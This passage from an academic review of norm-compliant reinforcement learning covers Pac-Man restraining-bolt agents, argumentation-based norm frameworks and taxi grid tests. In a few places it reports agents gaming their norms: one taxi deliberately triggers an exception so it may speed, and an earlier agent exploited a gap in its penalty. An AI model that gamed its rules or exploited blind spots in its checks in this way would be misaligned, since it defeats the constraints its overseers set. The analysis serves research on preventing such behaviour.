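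The penalties for this norm base came from a search with PPO, so DQN's poor result doesn't show that it can't handle conflicting norms. Under the hungry penalty vegan norms, which contain the same conflict and an additional norm but had their own penalty search, the DQN agent won 77.4% of its games and ate 0.86 ghosts per game. The additional norm is unlikely to make the conflict easier to resolve, so the different penalties are a more likely explanation for the better result. However, DQN also did much worse than PPO in the preliminary runs, where Neufeld and colleagues set the penalties by hand, so it seems to be the more fragile of the two.

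That norm base also included a contrary-to-duty obligation, tested over whole games. Pac-Man had to break the ban by eating a ghost early and then stop for a turn. The DQN agent always stopped, and the PPO agent failed to stop about three times for every 1,000 ghosts it ate. This test involved hundreds of thousands of ghosts, whereas the supervisor's test of a similar norm covered a single situation.

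### Learning from the screen

Neufeld and colleagues also report results for DQN agents that learned from screen images:

| Norm base | Missed deadlines per game | Forbidden ghosts eaten per game | Games won | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.714 | 3.651 (all ghosts) | 83.8% | 1497 |
| Vegan | – | 0.0009 | 88.1% | 837 |
| Vegetarian | – | 0.101 | 89.8% | 1176 |
| Hungry | 0.139 | – | 65.2% | 1260 |
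| Hungry, best trial | 0.074 | – | 85.8% | 1500 |

Under the vegan norm, the agents trained on images ate about one ghost in 1,100 games, even fewer than the agents given features. They broke the vegetarian norm about twice as often as the DQN agents with features. Neufeld and colleagues attribute this to the colours of the scared ghosts, which are very pale orange and very pale blue. Converting the images to grey probably made the problem worse, since it leaves only brightness to tell the ghosts apart. Under the hungry norm, the best trial did about as well as agents with features, but the average win rate was 20 percentage points lower, so training from images was much less reliable.

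The other three norm bases, which combine the deadline with a ban, did not produce good policies from images. Neufeld and colleagues attribute this to the delay between the mistake and the penalty. Pac-Man loses points as soon as it eats a ghost, but it loses points for failing to eat one only when its score reaches 100, perhaps many moves after it passed up the chance. The network has to work out which earlier decision caused the later penalty, while the more immediate penalty discourages it from eating ghosts.

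They suggest adding small rewards for progress, known as reward shaping. Li and colleagues tried this, giving their agents 6 points for each move towards the goal and taking away 6 for each move away, and their results give some reason for caution. One network's task success rose from 10.7% to 39.0%, but the share of episodes in which it finished without a violation rose only from 8.0% to 8.7%. For another network, that share fell from 12.7% to 7.3%. But these rewards were for progress with the task, and rewards for progress towards fulfilling a norm might work better.

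### Comparison with planning methods

Neufeld and colleagues compare their agents with OFTEN-DEEPRL and with the policy fixes of Adam and Eiter, using figures that Lopez-Miguel and colleagues published for both. The comparison covers only the vegan and vegetarian norms, the only ones for which the models that the planners need already existed.

| Method | Vegan: won (average score) | Vegan: violations per game | Vegetarian: won (average score) | Vegetarian: violations per game |
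|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restraining bolt, PPO | 89% (839) | 0.005 | 88% (963) | 0.024 |
| Restraining bolt, DQN | 93% (869) | 0.009 | 90% (1214) | 0.053 |
| OFTEN-DEEPRL | 89% (825) | 0.06 | 88% (1139) | 0.03 |
| Policy fixes | 88% (793) | 0.19 | 74% (900) | 0.05 |

For the vegan norm, both restraining-bolt agents scored higher than the planning methods and broke the norm far less often. For the vegetarian norm, the DQN agent scored highest but broke the norm more often than OFTEN-DEEPRL. The PPO agent broke it slightly less often than OFTEN-DEEPRL but scored 176 points lower. The choice among these three therefore depends on how much compliance matters relative to the score, which b is supposed to specify.

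Neufeld and colleagues acknowledge that their agents trained on more moves than those using the other methods, in which planning makes each training step much slower. Their vegan DQN agent trained for 2.5 million steps, but the search for its penalty required training another 500 agents, which took 1.25 billion steps. A fair comparison would give every method the same computing time and include the search in that time. It would also count the work of writing a model for the planner, which is harder to measure.

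### Who supplies the labels

All of these agents depend on labels that are correct in every state. The automaton for the vegan norm detects a violation only if something reports that Pac-Man has eaten a ghost. Neufeld and colleagues assume that a labelling function provides this information. In Pac-Man the game program can provide it, even for the agents that learn from images, so those agents did not have to recognise violations on the screen. A robot would need some kind of detector, such as a program that identifies objects in camera images.

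They warn that a faulty detector would cause undeserved penalties and missed violations, which could slow training and lead to worse policies. The penalty is 1,637 points, so if the detector wrongly reported an eaten ghost once in 1,000 steps, the agent would lose an average of 1.6 points per step, more than the 1 point the game already deducts. Missed violations would do less harm if they occurred at random. If the detector missed half of them, eating a ghost would still bring an average penalty of over 800 points, four times its reward. But if it always missed them in one part of the maze, the agent could learn to eat ghosts there, much as Neufeld's earlier agent learned to exploit the gap with the power pellet.

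Norms that depend on past events need correct labels after training too. If a detector wrongly reports that Pac-Man has eaten a ghost, the automaton for the hungry norm records the duty as fulfilled, and the agent has no reason to look for another ghost before the deadline.

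## Norms from several parties and norms that depend on context

In the methods described so far, one designer writes the agent's single norm base and ranks the norms where necessary. But a machine that works among people usually has to follow norms from several parties. A taxi company may want its cars to stop wherever a customer is waiting, while the police want traffic to keep moving. Both may agree that cars must not stop on the road and disagree only about the exceptions.

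Some researchers handle such disagreements with formal argumentation, a branch of logic for working out which claims to accept when some count against others.

### Arguments and attacks

An argument is a claim together with the reasons for it. In the standard version, which Phan Minh Dung introduced in 1995, each argument is simply a point in a graph. An attack is an arrow from one argument to another, and it means that the second falls if the first stands. The most cautious way to find the accepted arguments, called the grounded extension, is to

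1. accept every argument that has no attackers,
2. reject every argument that an accepted one attacks,
3. accept every argument whose attackers are all rejected, and repeat until nothing changes.

Any remaining arguments are undecided. For example, two arguments that attack each other stay undecided if nothing else attacks either of them.

In *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Alcaraz applies this to the ban on stopping on the road. The ban is an argument in the graph. The company's argument "this car is a taxi" attacks it, because taxis have to let customers in. Three further arguments attack the taxi argument: the taxi is out of service, a parking space is nearby, or the road is high-speed. Only arguments that hold in the current situation enter the graph.

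| Situation | Accepted arguments | Ban on stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Private car | The ban | Holds |
| Taxi in service | Taxi | Lapses |
| Taxi in service, parking space nearby | Parking space, the ban | Holds |

In the last row, the parking argument has no attackers, so it is accepted and defeats the taxi argument. The ban then has no accepted attacker, so a stop that would otherwise be allowed becomes a violation.

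A single designer could write the same exceptions in defeasible deontic logic, but with a graph, the company and the police can each supply their arguments without first agreeing on a common text.

### Three parties in one house

Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre (2018), in *Building Jiminy Cricket*, proposed an advisor named after the cricket who serves as Pinocchio's conscience. Their example is a smart home that detects a teenager smoking marijuana where this is illegal. The house can do nothing, alert the parents, or alert the police as well. It can't consult the interested parties on the spot, so a software "avatar" represents each of them. Their norms and the sensor data produce five arguments:

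- A (parents): Smoking is bad behaviour, so the house should alert the parents, and then it should not alert the police.
- B (law): Smoking is illegal, so the house should alert the police.
- C (manufacturer): The house should protect its customers' privacy unless the law requires a report.
- D (teenager): Smoking for a medical purpose does not count as illegal.
- E (sensors): The smoking is recreational.

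E defeats D. If the smoking were medical, E would not apply, D would defeat B, and the house would not call the police. As things are, A and B attack each other and B attacks C, so the cautious method leaves all three undecided.

Liao and colleagues therefore look for the largest sets of arguments that can defend themselves without internal conflict. There are two, {B, E} and {A, C, E}. To choose between them, the advisor ranks the values behind the arguments, with legality highest and health lowest. A "democratic" rule selects the set with the higher top value, which is {B, E}, so the house calls the police. An "elitist" rule compares the lowest values instead, and the sets tie because both include health. Whether the house calls the police can therefore depend on which rule is used, a technical choice that none of the parties made.

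Liao and colleagues reject always putting the law above the manufacturer's image. But when legality is ranked first, the democratic rule prefers any set that appeals to legality over any set that doesn't. They expect certification authorities to supply the ranking, though users could set it themselves in non-critical systems. They leave open how to decide the ranking. They also point out that a party may have an unfair advantage if it submits its norms after seeing everyone else's.

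In *The Jiminy Advisor*, the later version by Liao, Pardo and colleagues (2023), the advisor first checks whether the arguments settle the matter by themselves. It then combines the parties' norms, in case their joint expertise resolves the dilemma. It uses context-dependent rules to decide which party takes precedence only if both steps fail.

### Turning arguments into rewards

Jiminy recommends actions in advance, but the agent does not learn from what happens next. The framework in *AJAR* (2023) instead judges actions afterwards and uses the judgments to train agents that distribute energy in a smart grid. The reason, according to the slides *Machine Ethics and Normative Systems*, is that a designer may not know the correct action but can still judge one.

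In AJAR, each judging agent is responsible for one moral value. After every action, it finds the accepted arguments and counts those for and against the action. One formula for the reward is

reward = arguments for / (arguments for + arguments against)

or ½ if there are none of either kind. Suppose a judge for environmental sustainability accepts only "high gas emissions", which counts against the action. The reward is 0. If the device rarely runs, the neutral argument "not often activated" defeats the one about emissions, and the reward rises to ½.

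Like the supervisor's lesser-evil score, this formula depends on how the designer divides up the arguments. One argument on each side gives a reward of ½, but splitting the opposing argument in two lowers it to ⅓.

AJAR then merges the judges' rewards with the reward for the task, so an agent can make up for a bad verdict by earning more reward elsewhere. Alcaraz, who worked on AJAR, considers this acceptable for moral values, which often allow compromises, but not for norms.

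### The π-NoCCHIO architecture

Alcaraz combined the two ideas in π-NoCCHIO, where π is the usual symbol for a policy. It takes the avatars from Jiminy, the judging of past actions from AJAR, and separate Q-values for points and violations from Neufeld's norm-guided agent. A training step works as follows:

1. The agent acts, and the judge receives the resulting state.
2. A program extracts facts from the state, such as "stopped", "on the road" and "car park within 40 metres".
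3. For each norm, every avatar uses its constitutive norms to turn these facts into arguments.
4. The judge pools the arguments and attacks into one graph per norm and computes the grounded extension. If the norm is undecided, a ranking of the parties can remove one side of a mutual attack.
5. The judge returns −1 for each accepted norm that the agent has not complied with, and 0 for every other norm.
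6. The agent updates its two Q-values.

The agent chooses the move with the fewest expected violations and uses points to decide between ties. In Alcaraz's example, a customer is waiting for a taxi by the road near a car park. Stopping at once is worth 100 points but breaks the ban on stopping there. Driving at 70 km/h is worth 80 points but breaks the speed limit. Driving at 50 km/h is worth 60 points and driving at 30 km/h is worth 40, both without a violation, so the taxi drives to the car park at 50 km/h.

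The original supervisor had to predict what each move might lead to, whereas this judge only assesses the state the agent has reached. The judge also doesn't choose between conflicting norms, because the agent learns which course of action leads to the fewest violations. However, the agent has to commit violations during training to learn about them.

After training, the agent no longer needs the avatars. Removing them keeps the company's internal rules private, and investigators could reconnect them after an accident. A human operator can still switch a norm on or off through an extra label in the state if the agent has trained with such labels.

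If a norm is still undecided after the ranking, the judge treats it as not accepted and reports no violation, so an unresolved dispute lifts a ban. For a ban that protects people from injury, one might well prefer that the judge treat it as accepted by default.

### The taxi tests

Alcaraz tested the architecture on a 10 by 10 grid. A taxi earns 100 points for taking a passenger to a building, and loses 1 point for each slow move and half a point for each fast one. It must not drive on the pavement, speed, or stop on the road. One passenger waits on the road and another at a parking spot, where the taxi loses 5 points for a pick-up. The avatars represent the taxi company and the police. Each agent trained for two million steps, which took about ten minutes.

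| Version | Change | Behaviour after training |
|---|---|---|
| A | None | Scores 77 of the 79 points possible without a violation |
| B | Time costs nothing before the pick-up, which earns a bonus | Scores the maximum of 140.5 without a violation |
| C | A simulated operator sometimes enforces the speed limit despite an exception | Obeys the operator (no score reported) |
| D | A pavement tile offers a shortcut | Obeys under a strict ordering; takes the shortcut if the ordering tolerates one violation |

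In version A, the agent lost two points because its clock advanced only every five steps. It couldn't tell exactly when morning would end, so it took a step back before picking up the passenger.

These results show that an agent can be trained on verdicts from argument graphs. They provide little evidence about disputes between parties, because none of the graphs contained a mutual attack and the ranking of the parties was never used. Alcaraz also didn't compare the agent with one trained on a single norm base containing the same exceptions. In graphs this simple, both agents should receive the same verdicts.

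### Where the arguments come from

Alcaraz wrote the arguments for these tests by hand, and the three norms required ten constitutive norms. If the police avatar lacked the attack from "parking space nearby", the judge would report no violation when a taxi in service stopped beside an empty car park, and the agent would learn to stop there whenever doing so increased its reward.

To reduce this work, Alcaraz developed ARIA, an algorithm that builds an argument graph from records of past decisions. Each attribute value in the data, such as "safety = high", is a possible argument, and the decision to predict is the target. The search starts with the target alone and adds attacks one at a time, looking for the graph with the fewest wrong predictions. If two graphs have the same number of errors, it chooses the one with fewer attacks.

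On six standard data sets, ARIA was right in 91.5% of cases on average, compared with 89.5% for a support vector machine, a common type of classifier. The lead comes entirely from one set of heart-disease data, where ARIA scored 79.3% and the support vector machine 57.8%. On the other five, the support vector machine averaged about two percentage points more. The data sets cover topics such as flowers, wine and medical diagnosis, and none concerns norms.

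A seventh data set, closer to the subject, contained 200 decisions from the Moral Machine experiment, in which people chose whom a self-driving car should spare. Two versions of ARIA produced different graphs with the same accuracy, 98.4%. Both graphs justified sparing two people who were crossing legally over five who were not. In one graph, a difference in the number of children could have reversed this verdict, while in the other nothing could. High accuracy therefore doesn't establish that a graph contains the right exceptions, especially for situations that are rare in the data.

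ARIA also needs someone to identify the norm first. Records of behaviour may mix groups that understand the same norm differently, a problem that Alcaraz leaves to future work. The thesis tests each component separately, so no agent has yet trained on arguments that ARIA extracted.

*Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) describes an agent that learns its priorities from corrections, so the designer doesn't have to write them all in advance. After an action, a "moral judge" tells the agent which reason should have prevailed. In one example, the judge teaches the agent that hurrying to rescue people from the water outranks taking care not to push anyone off a bridge. A later correction reverses that priority. If two judges disagree, they could keep overruling each other.

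### Creating an exception on purpose

In version B of the taxi test, the agent delayed picking up its passenger until evening, when a taxi with a passenger counts as late and may exceed the speed limit. Its score is consistent with 45 points for the pick-up and 100 for the delivery, minus half a point for each of nine fast moves. Driving the same route within the speed limit would have scored 136, so speeding gained 4.5 points.

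Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance. The agent acts against a norm that an exception has defeated, and it has neither of two excuses:

- Something other than the agent caused the exception, and the agent has no compliant way to reach its goal.
- The exception arose on a compliant path to one of the agent's goals, and every compliant path would have caused it.

The definition as printed requires both excusing conditions, but in the thesis's examples either one is enough. For instance, a car may drive on the pavement if an obstacle blocks the only road, although this case meets only the first condition.

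Another example is a tram that may exceed the speed limit only when it is behind schedule. It waits at a stop to collect more passengers and then speeds to make up the time. The delay does not excuse the speeding, because the tram could have left on time and kept to the limit.

The proposed remedy gives the agent further Q-values, which estimate how likely it is to defeat a norm and to act against it. The agent counts as responsible for an exception if another available action would have made the exception less likely. Alcaraz tested three lexicographic orderings, all of which put avoiding violations first:

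- "Lex" next avoids acting against norms whose exceptions the agent caused, and then maximises reward. The tram leaves on time.
- "Lex-C" also puts reaching goals, and then complying with defeated norms, ahead of reward. A car facing a blocked road takes a legal detour, whereas under Lex it would drive on the pavement.
- "Lex-O" also excuses exceptions that arise while the agent pursues another goal. A household that shares energy with its neighbours may then use the resulting permission to buy more from the grid.

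On six small test cases, an agent that only maximised reward behaved correctly in one, Lex in four, Lex-C in five and Lex-O in all six. Alcaraz built these cases to represent different combinations of the factors in the definition, and didn't rerun the taxi test with the remedy. Lex-C and Lex-O also need someone to label the agent's goals.

The definition covers only norms with exceptions. It doesn't cover a Pac-Man that stalls to keep its deadline for eating a ghost from arriving, because no exception defeats the norm to eat the ghost.

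### Flexibility and legibility

Argument graphs let parties with different views contribute to the same norm and make each verdict easy to explain. If someone asks why the smart home called the police, the system can answer that the teenager's medical defence failed because the sensors showed recreational use.

It is harder to see in advance what a norm requires when it depends on context. The graph for stopping on the road has four arguments that may or may not hold, which gives 16 possible situations. The ban on stopping lapses in only one of them, when the car is a taxi in service on an ordinary road with no parking space nearby. One sentence can still express this. Alcaraz also timed the calculation on a graph with 2,000 arguments and 13,000 attacks. The program took 6 milliseconds, but no person could take in such a graph at a glance.

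A party can also change a norm's effect without changing its wording. If the company added an argument that defeats "parking space nearby", taxis would be allowed to stop beside car parks again. Because the verdicts shape the Q-values during training, the agent would have to retrain before the change affected its driving, whereas an edit to the original supervisor's norm base takes effect at the next move.
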